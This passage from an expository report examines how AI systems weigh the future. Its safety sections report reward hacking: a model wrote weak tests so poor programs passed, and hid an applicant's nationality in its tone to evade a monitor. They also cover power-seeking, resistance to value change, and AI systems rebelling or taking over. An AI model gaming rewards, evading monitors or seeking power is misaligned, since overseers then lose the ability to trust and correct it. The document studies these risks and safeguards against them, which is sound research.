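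They conclude that a system needs normative assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, and that observation cannot supply these assumptions. They compare this to David Hume's point that facts about what is do not settle what ought to be. In practice people share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally. A system would need assumptions of this kind to decide whether a smoker's impatience is part of what the smoker wants or a flaw in how the smoker plans.

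### Methods that include the bias

Once a designer has made such an assumption, a system can make useful inferences. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases, and calculates how likely each one is given what a person did. In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Another doughnut shop was nearer, so her route makes little sense whichever food she prefers, unless she is naive about temptation. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

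Each restaurant in the model has an immediate reward and a delayed one, so doughnuts can be tempting but worse overall. Evans and colleagues applied the model to three trips by one person, who went to a doughnut shop twice and to the cafe once, after a detour like Beth's. They inferred a 0.59 probability that this person preferred the cafe. Using a model without time inconsistency, they instead inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and that the trip to the cafe was a random mistake.

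Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent thought the diner preferred the cafe. That is close to an even split, and because the diner was imaginary, there was no true preference to check the answers against. In another experiment, people wrote their own explanations of a single trip and mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need a better standard than human judgement.

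Researchers have also questioned other parts of the standard model. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) shows that a method that assumes a rational planner can misjudge the goals of people whose decisions combine fast habits with slow deliberation. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still learning how to get what they want. They prove that some methods can recover such a person's rewards in certain settings, and that no guarantee is possible in others.

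Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, reverse the usual problem by taking the rewards as known and estimating the discount function. Their method uses the moments when someone switches from one action to another. The two actions must be equally good for that person at such a moment, so the method searches for the discount curve that makes their values equal. In two simulated tasks, the best-fitting curves were close to the true one. The method does not solve the identification problem, because it assumes that the observer already knows what the person wants.

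One of the simulated tasks also shows that a hyperbolic curve can be reasonable. A person chooses between spending income and investing it, while facing a constant risk of losing everything, whose size they don't know. The longer they go without a loss, the smaller the risk probably is. Under the formula that Schultheis and colleagues use, someone who at first expects a 10 per cent yearly risk might expect only 5 per cent after 20 safe years. The simulated person spends at first and invests later. This change is not time inconsistency, because the person has learned that the risk is probably smaller. A system that treated it as present bias would remove a sensible allowance for danger.

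### When an accurate model of the person does worse

A realistic model of someone's impatience doesn't always lead to better help. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) simulates an AI system that nudges people towards a goal, such as doing their physiotherapy. At each step the system can intervene, for example by reminding the person that the exercises will let them play sport again. An intervention makes the person less impatient for one step. The system earns 1 point if the person reaches the goal, loses 1 if they settle for a distraction such as television, and loses 0.1 for each intervention.

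All the simulated people discount hyperbolically, with a known κ between 0.1 and 5. The question is whether the system should model them that way or use a constant discount factor γ, which takes far less computing. Moore and colleagues propose γ = 1/(1+κ). This matches the hyperbolic curve's weight on the next step but gives later steps less weight, so the system tends to overestimate people's impatience.

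For example, suppose κ is 1 and the person can have a distraction worth 0.3 now or a goal worth 1 two steps later. The goal is worth ⅓ to the person, which is more than the distraction, so they will pursue it without help. The system calculates the goal's value as ½ × ½ = ¼, which is less than the distraction, so it sends an unnecessary reminder. But under some simplifying assumptions, Moore and colleagues prove that the system never misses an intervention that the person needs. An older approximation, γ = exp(−κ), has the same guarantee but causes more unnecessary interventions.

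The researchers tested the methods on 1,000 random tasks, with five runs each. When the system had to learn how the environment worked, the constant γ earned more points than the hyperbolic model. The hyperbolic model predicted people's values more accurately overall, but its few mistakes more often led the system to miss a necessary intervention. When they gave it the true description of the environment, it did about as well as a system with full information. A system that intervened at every step had a false-positive rate of 0.8, compared with 0.075 for the older approximation and less than that for the new one.

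These results come from simulated people in small tasks of 8 to 20 states. The simulations included no preference reversals or commitments, the usual reasons for caring about hyperbolic discounting. The study does suggest that the best model for predicting when to send a reminder may be a poor description of what a person values.

### Should a system correct present bias?

Moore and colleagues stipulate that the goal is worth more than the distraction. With real people, a designer has to decide whether to serve the preferences they act on or the ones they would endorse if they knew the facts and thought calmly.

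A system that takes people's choices at face value can serve them badly. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day but wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. A system that learned only from this person's purchases would keep offering cigarettes. Someone with quasi-hyperbolic discounting also agrees with the long-run view at almost every moment. Before Wednesday, they give the effort of Wednesday's exercise and its benefits the next day nearly equal weight. On Wednesday, the effort counts for much more. If they pay to restrict their own choices in advance, the long-run view is clearly their own.

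But the earlier selves may agree partly because none of them has to do the exercise. Modelling the person as a series of selves playing a game against each other doesn't determine whose preferences should count. Pitis would settle this with axioms that require consistency over time. In his framework, the preferences come from a designer who chooses as if behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which situation the agent will be in. A designer who adopts this framework has already decided that a change of mind without new information is a mistake.

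Another risk is paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. If the designer wrongly assumes that someone values fitness more than rest, the system will push them towards a life they don't want. It may then treat their resistance as further evidence of present bias. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that watching the person for longer would not expose the error. A company with an accurate model of people's temptations could also exploit them, for instance by choosing a route that takes Alice past the doughnut shop.

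A system can help without deciding which self is right by offering a commitment device that the person can accept or refuse. Suppose someone joining a gym can pledge in advance to forfeit 2 units if they go home without exercising. At the gym door, going home is worth −2 and exercising −1, so they exercise. A sophisticated person who foresees this will join, since the whole plan is worth 1 when judged from the start. Accepting the pledge also gives the system better evidence of present bias than the person's ordinary choices would.

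A naive person expects to exercise anyway and sees no reason to pay for a commitment device, so refusing one doesn't show that someone has no present bias. A pledge also still applies if the member injures a knee, unless it includes exceptions. Where commitment is unsuitable, a system could ask people for their plans well in advance and remind them later, while leaving the final choice to them. The more serious or permanent a decision is, the stronger the reason to ask before assuming that a choice was a mistake.

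### People who leave no data

Even a perfect correction for present bias would show only how patient people are about their own lives. Someone who cannot stop smoking may care deeply about people in the distant future, and someone who saves carefully for retirement may not care at all what happens after their death.

If none of the observed choices affects people in 2200, every possible weight on those people fits the data equally well. Researchers may learn a lot about how drivers feel about hills from the 110 million trips in the Google Maps study, but drivers take the same routes whether they would sacrifice a great deal for later generations or nothing.

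A designer could extend a discount curve measured in everyday choices to later generations, but the result would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. If someone's choices over days and weeks fit a hyperbolic curve with a κ of 0.01 a day, that curve gives outcomes a century away a weight of about 0.003. The constant γ that Moore and colleagues would substitute gives them a weight of about 10⁻¹⁵⁸. Their substitute is meant for nudging people towards nearby goals, and the person's everyday choices don't support either figure as a view about the next century.

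Bequests, donations and votes on climate policy are more relevant, because they can affect people not yet born. But they have the same problem as the concert example. Someone who gives nothing to projects for the distant future may not care about later people, or may doubt that the projects work, expect later people to be richer, or have no money to spare.

Asking people directly avoids some of this confusion. When Drupp and colleagues surveyed experts on discounting, the most common answer for pure time preference was zero. Nobody could have learned this from how the experts spent or saved their own money. A survey of the public would need to specify how many people each option helps, how certain the help is and how well off those people would otherwise be. Without these details, a preference for helping people now might reflect doubt that later help would arrive, rather than pure time preference.

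Even a perfect survey would measure only how much living people care about future people. If people today gave those alive in 2200 one hundredth of the weight they give themselves, a system built to satisfy today's preferences would do the same, although the people of 2200 will care about their own lives as much as we care about ours. A system could eventually learn from the behaviour of people born in 2150, but by then it would have made decisions that shaped the world they were born into and perhaps determined how many of them were born.

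## Whether a training setting becomes a lasting attitude

An AI system could also acquire an attitude to time as a side effect of training, without anyone having chosen or inferred it. This time preference is the pattern in the system's own choices between sooner and later outcomes, and researchers have to test the finished system to find it. The discount factor and episode length in the training code are different from this preference. The discount factor γ sets how much credit the training algorithm gives an action for rewards that come some steps later. The episode length sets when an attempt at a task ends, after which nothing affects the reward.

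### What language-model training discounts

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, it typically writes a whole answer and then gets a single reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1, and researchers have rarely explored other values. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) also calls this setting common practice. Every answer ends, so the return is finite without discounting.

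When γ is 1, a token's credit does not depend on its distance from the reward. *TPPO* (2026) shows that a token should then receive credit equal to the change it makes in the probability of eventual success. A token that raises this probability from 40 to 50 per cent should receive 0.1, whether the answer ends 10 tokens later or 10,000.

Developers often also train agents, which take many actions before they finish, without discounting. *SAGE* (2026) sets γ to 1 for an agent that can search documents up to eight times, and *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that get one undiscounted reward at the end. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines an undiscounted total for the whole attempt with a discounted return for each step.

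Even with a γ of 1, the end of the episode is a finite horizon, so the setting doesn't make a system patient about the world. If a model advised the village to cut down its wood, its reward would depend on how a checker rated the advice. A timber shortage decades later would affect that reward only if the checker thought of it.

Some developers do discount rewards, usually to save time and computing. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI describes one such method in *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), an account of an agent that averages 23 steps per task. When the agent succeeds, each step's reward is multiplied by γ once for every step that remained. The company doesn't disclose γ, but if it were 0.95, the first step of a successful 23-step search would earn 0.32 of the full reward, and the first step of a ten-step search 0.63.

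In *GEM*, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) used a discount factor γ of 0.9 for games and for questions that require searching, and 1 for other tasks. In one game, a model guesses a number between 1 and 50 and learns after each guess whether the number is higher or lower. At γ = 0.999, success is worth 0.995 on the sixth guess and 0.991 on the tenth, so the agent gains little by finishing sooner. In their example, the agent trained this way repeated guesses and used up its ten turns. At γ = 0.9, success is worth 0.59 on the sixth guess and 0.39 on the tenth, and the agent learned to halve the remaining range each time, which takes at most six guesses.

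Liu and colleagues point out that a popular training method fixes the discount factor γ at 1 when developers apply it to whole interactions. With this method, developers often limit the number of turns instead, so the episode length serves the same purpose as discounting.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the reward for a correct answer by a discount factor γ once for every token of reasoning. They prove that if γ is close enough to 1, the best policy is the shortest of the most accurate policies. On school mathematics problems, discounting shortened one model's answers by 22 per cent and another's by 13 per cent, with almost no change in accuracy. A lower γ can reduce accuracy. For example, if 100 tokens of reasoning give an 80 per cent chance of success and 200 tokens give 90 per cent, any γ below about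 0.9988 favours the shorter answer.

According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a fixed penalty per token would be riskier than discounting because a model may learn to stop early to avoid it. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a hard problem takes 1,000 tokens and the model solves it one time in five. With a penalty of 0.0005 per token, the expected reward for trying is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so giving up at once is better. With discounting, the expected reward for trying is always above zero.

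### Steps of work and calendar years

These discount factors do change how models work. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that lowering γ on the reward for correct answers made a model quickly abandon approaches that did not seem to lead straight to an answer. But a low γ doesn't always make a model hurry. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write fast code for graphics chips, with four attempts at each task. Each attempt earned its own score plus discounted credit for later ones, at a γ of 0.4, so the first attempt got 6.4 per cent of the credit for the fourth. This model did worse on its first attempt than models trained under other reward schemes, including one with a γ of 0.8, but improved the most over eight attempts.

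In all these cases, γ applies to tokens, guesses or attempts. Suppose someone asks a model whether to plant pines that mature in 30 years or oaks that take 120. A discount on tokens would favour whichever recommendation took fewer tokens to reach, so if both took the same number, it would give the model no reason to prefer pines.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) distinguishes between a discount factor for each round of offers and one for real time. The experimenters set the first in the agent's instructions, while the second belongs to whomever the agent represents. A round takes seconds. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 per round values a deal ten rounds away at 35 per cent of its full value, though its client may lose almost nothing by waiting a few minutes. Even agents that work under time limits, like those in *Timely Machine* (2026), have time budgets based on how long their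 own steps take.

A per-step discount could act as a discount on dates if each step represented a date. In a business simulation that gives a reward every simulated day, a γ of 0.99 would discount later days' profits. A model trained this way might also give less weight to real people in 2150, but that is conjecture. Researchers could test it by training copies of one model with different values of γ and asking them all the same questions about the long term. The experiments on discounted training described above measured only task scores and length, so they don't show whether this happens.

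### What language models choose

*Utility Engineering* (2025) had models choose between $1,000 now and various sums after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the sum a model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that sum were $1,250 after a year, money a year away would have a weight of 0.8. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, a hyperbolic curve fitted the weights closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Hyperbolic curves also fitted better as models got larger, though the main analysis left out models with inconsistent answers.

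The researchers conclude that larger models give considerable weight to the future. The shape of the curve doesn't establish this, because a hyperbolic curve can also fall steeply. Five years of data are also weak evidence of how a model, or a person, weighs outcomes centuries away.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between money today and more money later. The table converts the paper's estimates of the hyperbolic discount rate κ into the value today of $100 received in a year.

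| Respondent | κ per day | Value today of $100 in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | $10 |
| Human control group | 0.013 | $17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $52 |
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | $63 |

The models seem several times more patient than people, but far less patient than an agent that discounts at 2 per cent a year and so values $100 next year at $98 today.

This patience disappeared when Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied the later sum until a model changed its choice. The median κ for Qwen3-4B rose to 0.018, above the questionnaire figure for people. When the same model wrote out its reasoning first, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, writing that immediate access to money is useful.

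In another test, 30 models chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Some versions gave a date by which the result mattered. If that date is two years away, only the smaller sum arrives in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model, chose the larger sum about half the time, and with the two-year deadline its choice depended entirely on which option was listed first. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time with deadlines of one to five years. Some of the inconsistency therefore seems to be a weakness of less capable models.

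Erdem and Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, asked seven models what sums in one year and in ten years would be as good as $100 now. The median answers were $105 and $259, compared with $200 and $1,000 in a combined sample made up mostly of national medians from a survey of 53 countries. The models may have been calculating interest, since $100 grows to $105 in one year at 5 per cent and to $259 in ten years at 10 per cent. If so, their answers are no evidence of pure time preference. Erdem and Ashok also report that four models had a yearly discount factor above 1, which would mean valuing later money more than present money. But by their own formula, the answers they list allow no factor above about 0.97.

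Instructions and other interventions can also shift a model's choices so easily that its preferences are hard to call attitudes. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, found that two reasoning models chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), researchers steered models towards sadness, and several then did not consistently choose to wait more often when the reward for waiting was larger. Rios-Sialer and colleagues directly altered one model's internal activity and multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4.

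All these tests concern money, with delays of ten years at most. They don't measure whether a model gives a life in 2150 the same weight as a life today. A better test would use choices about lives and change only the date. Another could change only the number of people.

*Utility Engineering* provides the closest evidence about numbers in another experiment, where models compared different quantities of goods, including human lives. The formula a ln(N) + b, where N is the quantity, often fitted their preferences very well. Under this formula, saving 1,000 lives instead of 100 adds as much utility as saving 10,000 instead of 1,000. An agent that used the formula to evaluate gambles would be indifferent between saving 1,000 people for certain and a coin toss between saving 100 and saving 10,000, though the toss saves 5,050 on average. The experiment compared groups such as the inhabitants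 of different countries, so we can't tell from it how models would value a larger population in the future.

### How an attitude could outlast a model

Companies replace their models often, so an attitude would have to survive many replacements to affect people a century from now. It could pass from one model to the next through training data. Developers already use language models to judge the answers of other models, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes a method in which an earlier version of a model supplies the preferences used to train the next. If the earlier version favoured advice that brings quick benefits, its successor might learn to do the same, though this effect on time preferences is conjecture.

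A model might also oppose changes to its values. *Utility Engineering* measured how models valued futures in which one of their preferences had reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of strong preferences, though the researchers say this doesn't show that present models resist such changes. An agent with inconsistent discounting would have a separate reason to lock in its current discount weights. In the same study, training a small model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly raised its agreement with the assembly from 73 to 91 per cent.

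Written rules could preserve an attitude through several generations of models. A developer might put a discount rate in the document that describes how its models should behave, and later staff might copy it without reconsidering it. The discount rates that the American government set in 2003 lasted 20 years in this way, before officials replaced them for a time.

Institutions that defer to AI advice could have a similar effect. If many pension funds and ministries consulted the same few models, a slight preference for early benefits in those models would influence all their plans, and later models might learn from the results. Erdem and Ashok cite an industry estimate that 65 per cent of organisations regularly use generative AI in at least one business function. But organisations can use AI without deferring to it, and advice that changes with the order of the options would not push them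 all in the same direction.

Patient agents could also gain influence by saving more. Suppose two agents earn 3 per cent a year on their wealth, and their wellbeing rises by the same amount each time their consumption doubles. As with the renewable stock, each then consumes a share of its wealth equal to its discount rate. An agent with a discount rate of 2 per cent sees its wealth grow by 1 per cent a year, while one with a rate of 0.1 per cent sees it grow by 2.9 per cent. If the patient agent starts with 1 per cent of their combined wealth, it owns half after about 250 years and 99 per cent after about 500. Frank Ramsey described a similar tendency among families in 1928.

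The arithmetic is sound, but applying it to AI is conjecture. Doing so assumes that AI systems can own property or control it indefinitely, that both agents earn the same return, and that nobody intervenes. An extra yearly tax of 1.9 per cent on the patient agent's wealth would remove its advantage. A patient agent could also save for a thousand years for a goal of its own and give no weight to the people alive then.

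Competition between developers makes it harder for any one attitude to spread everywhere, since a customer who dislikes one model's advice can try another. But competition could also spread an attitude if most customers rewarded the same thing, such as projects that show results before the next election.

People in the future could still retrain or replace a system whose attitude they rejected, if they noticed the problem and still had the power to do so. A small bias towards earlier benefits might be hard to notice, because the people it harmed might not be born for a century. Developers could test for it before each release by giving the model pairs of cases that differ only in their dates.

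## Short-sighted and easily satisfied AI as safety measures

If tests show that a model gives little weight to the distant future, its developer might prefer to keep it that way. Plans to gain power tend to require sacrifices at the start and bring benefits much later, so an agent that disregards those benefits has less reason to follow such plans. Another proposal is to make AI systems easily satisfied, so that they value a small guaranteed payment more than a risky attempt to seize everything. Both proposals rely on kinds of objectives that can give future people almost no weight, though future people would also suffer if an AI system took control permanently.

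### Why gaining power takes patience

Suppose an agent could give up 1 unit of reward a day for 100 days to gain control of a company that would then bring it an extra 10 units a day forever. The plan is worthwhile if γ¹⁰⁰ is above 1/11, which means a daily discount factor γ above about 0.976. An agent with a γ of 0.99 would carry out the plan, and one with a γ of 0.95 would not.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define an agent's power as its ability to achieve a wide range of goals from where it is. They imagine drawing a reward for every state at random, take the value V\* of the best policy from the agent's present state s, and average over many draws:

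power(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can't change it. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Because the definition of power includes the discount factor γ, the same action can count as seeking power at one value of γ and giving it up at another. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), shows this in a small environment. A building with two doors illustrates the idea. The left door leads to a hall with three rooms, and the right door leads to a hall, then a corridor, then nine rooms. The agent stays forever in the room it enters, and every reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The best of three such numbers averages 0.75, and the best of nine averages 0.9. The left hall therefore has a power of 0.75 at any γ, and the right hall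 0.5 + 0.4γ. Going right seeks more power only if γ is above 0.625.

The discount factor also affects which door is best. When γ is close to 1, the best door is the one that leads to the best of the twelve rooms, and for three quarters of all reward functions that is the right door. When γ is 0, only the rewards of the two halls matter, so each door is best for half of all reward functions. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that in many environments where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Shutdown leaves only one option. Their theorems describe optimal policies, and they leave systems that have learned imperfectly to later work.

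*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Koen Holtman, 2021) includes an agent design that uses a short receding horizon as a safety measure. The agent plans as if the world would end at that horizon.

### Long plans that survive a short horizon

Discounting shrinks a late reward but never reduces it to zero, so a large enough reward can still justify the wait. If control of the company brought a million units a day instead of 10, agents with a γ of 0.95 and 0.9 would both carry out the plan. With a strict horizon of 50 days, neither would carry it out, however large the reward.

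Discounting also fails to prevent long-term plans that sacrifice no immediate reward. Suppose an agent can finish today's task in two equally good ways, but one also gives it a password that will be useful in ten years. Any discount factor γ above zero makes the option with the password slightly better. At a daily γ of 0.9, a reward in ten years counts for about 10⁻¹⁶⁷ of its value, which ordinary computer arithmetic would round away when adding it to today's reward. With a strict horizon shorter than ten years, the agent is indifferent between the two options, so it might still keep the password by chance.

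Power that grows quickly causes a more serious problem. Suppose an agent can use its servers each day either to earn 1 unit of reward per server or to acquire 12 per cent more servers. With n servers and a daily γ of 0.9, earning from now on is worth 10n. Expanding for one day and then earning is worth 0.9 × 1.12 × 10n, or 10.08n. The comparison is the same every day, so the agent expands forever, even though its effective horizon is only ten days. It would stop expanding only if γ were below about 0.893. The fishery manager made the same comparison between growth and discounting when deciding how many fish to leave in the water.

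A receding horizon can fail too. With a ten-day window, the best plan is to expand today and earn for the next nine days, which brings 10.08n, compared with 10n for earning on all ten days. The agent makes the same plan again each day, so it also expands every day. With a nine-day window it never expands. A designer therefore can't tell whether a horizon is short enough without estimating how fast the agent could gain power.

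### Myopic training with far-sighted approval

A designer can also make the training short-sighted. In myopic training, no update to the system depends on consequences beyond a short time limit. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine this with an overseer who thinks ahead. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and its purpose is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designer would not want. It works as follows:

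1. The agent takes one step, such as writing tests for a program.
2. The overseer gives the step an immediate reward and adds an approval reward, which is a prediction of how useful the step will be later.
3. The training algorithm makes steps with a high combined reward more likely. It passes no reward back from later steps.
4. The agent takes its next step, such as writing the program, and the overseer scores that step separately.

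For the training algorithm, this is the same as setting γ to 0. The agent can still learn to do things that help later, but only if the overseer sees why they would help. In the example of the village's wood, felling earns an immediate reward of 10 and waiting earns nothing. An overseer who values the later houses at 16 would add an approval of 16 for waiting, and the agent would learn to wait. An overseer who discounted at 0.9 per decade would add only 5.6, and the agent would learn to fell the trees. Under MONA, how much later people count therefore depends on the overseer instead of the discount factor.

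Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings, two with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model. In a programming task, the model first wrote tests and earned a reward if they were valid and correct. It then earned a reward for writing a program that passed its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that a poor program could pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it wrote better programs despite earning a lower measured reward.

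In another task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers biased the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It praised a Welsh applicant's finances and questioned those of an English applicant with the same income and expenses. The MONA model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality on the form made little difference to its results.

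In the third setting, an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a small grid. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the published data that ordinary training produced this trick 91.5 per cent of the time. Training with MONA never produced it, and the agent behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

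Those results used an ideal overseer. Heath also tried overseers that had to learn what to approve. The best reported run had no reward hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it had probably learned very little. The agent may not have learned how to hack its reward, so this run is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe.

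The approval must be based on a prediction of the results, not on the results themselves. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the decisions of a second, frozen copy of the model, the first copy learned to influence the second through its tone, and the hidden use of nationality returned. This restriction matters less for decisions whose results take a century to appear, since those results would come too late to use in training anyway. It is a greater drawback when the results would arrive within months and could be used to correct the overseer's mistakes.

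MONA also doesn't prevent an agent from cheating in a single step, for example by flattering the overseer. And because it removes only the reward for long-term scheming, a model that has acquired long-term goals in some other way could still pursue them.

Farquhar and colleagues expect some loss of performance, because an agent trained this way won't learn good strategies that its overseer cannot understand. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that experts took for a blunder until it helped win the game. In early 2025, they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, where the risks were still limited. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that simple forms of myopic training could produce agents that cannot plan for the long term and so would be unsuitable for many uses. It presents approval as a partial remedy,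 since people can often recognise a useful step they could not have thought of. No one has yet measured how much performance this preserves in the most capable systems.

### Satisfying an AI with small payments

An AI system may acquire long-term goals even if its developer tries to prevent it. As a safeguard for that case, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) that developers make AI systems risk-averse in resources, so that each further unit of money, computing power or material is worth less to the system than the one before. People could then pay a system with the wrong goals to cooperate.

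Their main example gives a system with w dollars the utility

u(w) = 1 − exp(−0.01w)

This is the exponential curve used earlier for future lives, with dollars in place of lives and k at $100. Suppose the system thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of winning it the whole universe and would otherwise leave it with nothing. Since utility can't exceed 1, rebelling is worth 0.5. If people offer $394 and the system thinks there is a 51 per cent chance they will pay, cooperating is worth 0.51 × (1 − e⁻³·⁹⁴), or about 0.5001, so the system cooperates. With the same chance of being paid, a system that valued resources in proportion to their amount would demand about 98 per cent of the universe.

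The necessary payment depends on how much more likely payment is than a successful rebellion. The table rounds it up to the next dollar.

| Chance of being paid | Chance that rebellion succeeds | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50% | $394 |
| 60% | 50% | $180 |
| 90% | 50% | $82 |
| 90% | 10% | $12 |
| 50% | 51% | No amount is enough |

If the system discounts later payments at 10 per cent a year, $394 is worth about as much to it as 10 cents a day. A more patient system would accept a lower daily wage, because later payments would count for more.

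As with the curve for future lives, background wealth that is the same under every option doesn't change the system's choices. Becoming rich therefore wouldn't make it more willing to gamble, and trainers could reward the right choice without knowing how much it thought it owned. But a system that was far too risk-averse would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than accept a 51 per cent chance of $394.

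The proposal fails if the system is nearly certain that it could take over. Thornley and MacAskill expect less powerful systems to come first, and hope to pay them to reveal their real goals and help with safety research.

### How far the training generalises

Developers can train a system on small gambles but can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training would affect choices about enormous gambles. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on prizes of up to $100, then gave it hypothetical choices with astronomically large prizes, in which one option stood for cooperating with people.

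| Training method | Share of astronomical choices where the model cooperated |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Steering the model's internal activity | 39% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Imitating correct answers | about 70% |

The effect carried over, at least in part, to stakes 98 orders of magnitude larger, and the researchers found similar results in four other models. They conclude that the effect isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable safeguard. If the model rebelled in the other 30 per cent of cases and each choice were independent, it would have a 97 per cent chance of rebelling at least once in ten opportunities. The prizes were also imaginary, so the test shows the model's stated choices, not how it would behave with a real opportunity.

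In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described the desired character to the model instead of showing it examples of correct answers. They wrote statements such as "I am risk-averse", with a formula for the curve, and trained four models to behave as though this description were always in their prompt. On unfamiliar kinds of decisions about risk, the best versions of two Qwen models chose correctly 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained on examples. On two Gemma models, training on examples worked at least as well. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious and turned down gambles it should have taken.

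As a side effect, the training made all four models more likely to prefer immediate rewards to later ones in a questionnaire. This was the largest consistent change outside their attitudes to risk. It matters for future people, although the questionnaire doesn't measure how a model would treat people in 2150. The result suggests that developers can't assume that changing a model's attitude to risk will leave its attitude to time unchanged.

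### If such a system governed by its own preferences

Suppose a system with one of these traits managed a country's land and energy and followed only its own preferences. A system with a short horizon would have no reason to leave anything for people after its end date, like the fishery agent in its final burst. A system with the risk-averse curve would have almost no reason to want a large future. If it applied the curve to lives saved, with 0.01 per life instead of per dollar, it would rather save 500 people for certain than take a 99 per cent chance of saving eight billion.

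An AI that is risk-averse about resources need not be risk-averse about lives. In tests by Dhoot and colleagues, risk aversion about resources carried over strongly to hours of computing time in the Gemma models and more weakly to lives saved. Broad generalisation is welcome when risk aversion is meant to guard against rebellion, but an AI acting as a steward of future generations should not treat saving the thousandth life as almost worthless.

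Thornley and MacAskill also warn that, because the curve has no floor, a tiny chance of vast suffering can outweigh any gain. They imagine an AI that cares only about human welfare and is risk-averse about it. People ask it to do something that would almost certainly benefit everyone but would slightly raise the risk of a hellish future. The AI might refuse, or even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out that future.

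Payments can reduce this problem, because the AI could use them to make a catastrophe slightly less bad. If it is at least 90 per cent sure of having money to spend in a catastrophe, it should tolerate instructions that multiply the risk by about ten. Some useful instructions might multiply a very low risk by a thousand, so Thornley and MacAskill advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with unconstrained welfare maximisation. Any concern the AI has for welfare should give way to rules, laws and human instructions.

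### Leaving the long view to people

That advice suggests that people should decide what the future should be like and AI systems should help them get there. An AI system's own attitude to the year 2150 would then matter much less, because the system would be carrying out a human plan.

Much long-term work consists of short tasks. A forestry agency that wants mature oaks in 2150 could have one AI system map the soil, another choose this year's seedlings and another plan the spring planting. Each task takes weeks, and people can check the results against the long-term plan. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes a similar case for systems that do well-defined tasks with limited resources. It argues that curing diseases and dealing with climate change require deep expertise but rarely full autonomy.

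However, important consequences can be left out of every system's task. If one system designs waste containers to last 60 years and another chooses the cheapest site for the next decade, neither has any reason to consider a leak in 2140. A person has to include that leak in one of the tasks, which takes the foresight the systems lack.

The arrangement also gives future generations only as much weight as the people in charge give them. An official who expects to leave office in four years may approve steps that look good within four years. People can at least debate and change their priorities, whereas an agent with a fixed discount factor γ has no reason to reconsider it. But if AI systems draw up all the options, people may have to choose between plans that all neglect the same future generations.

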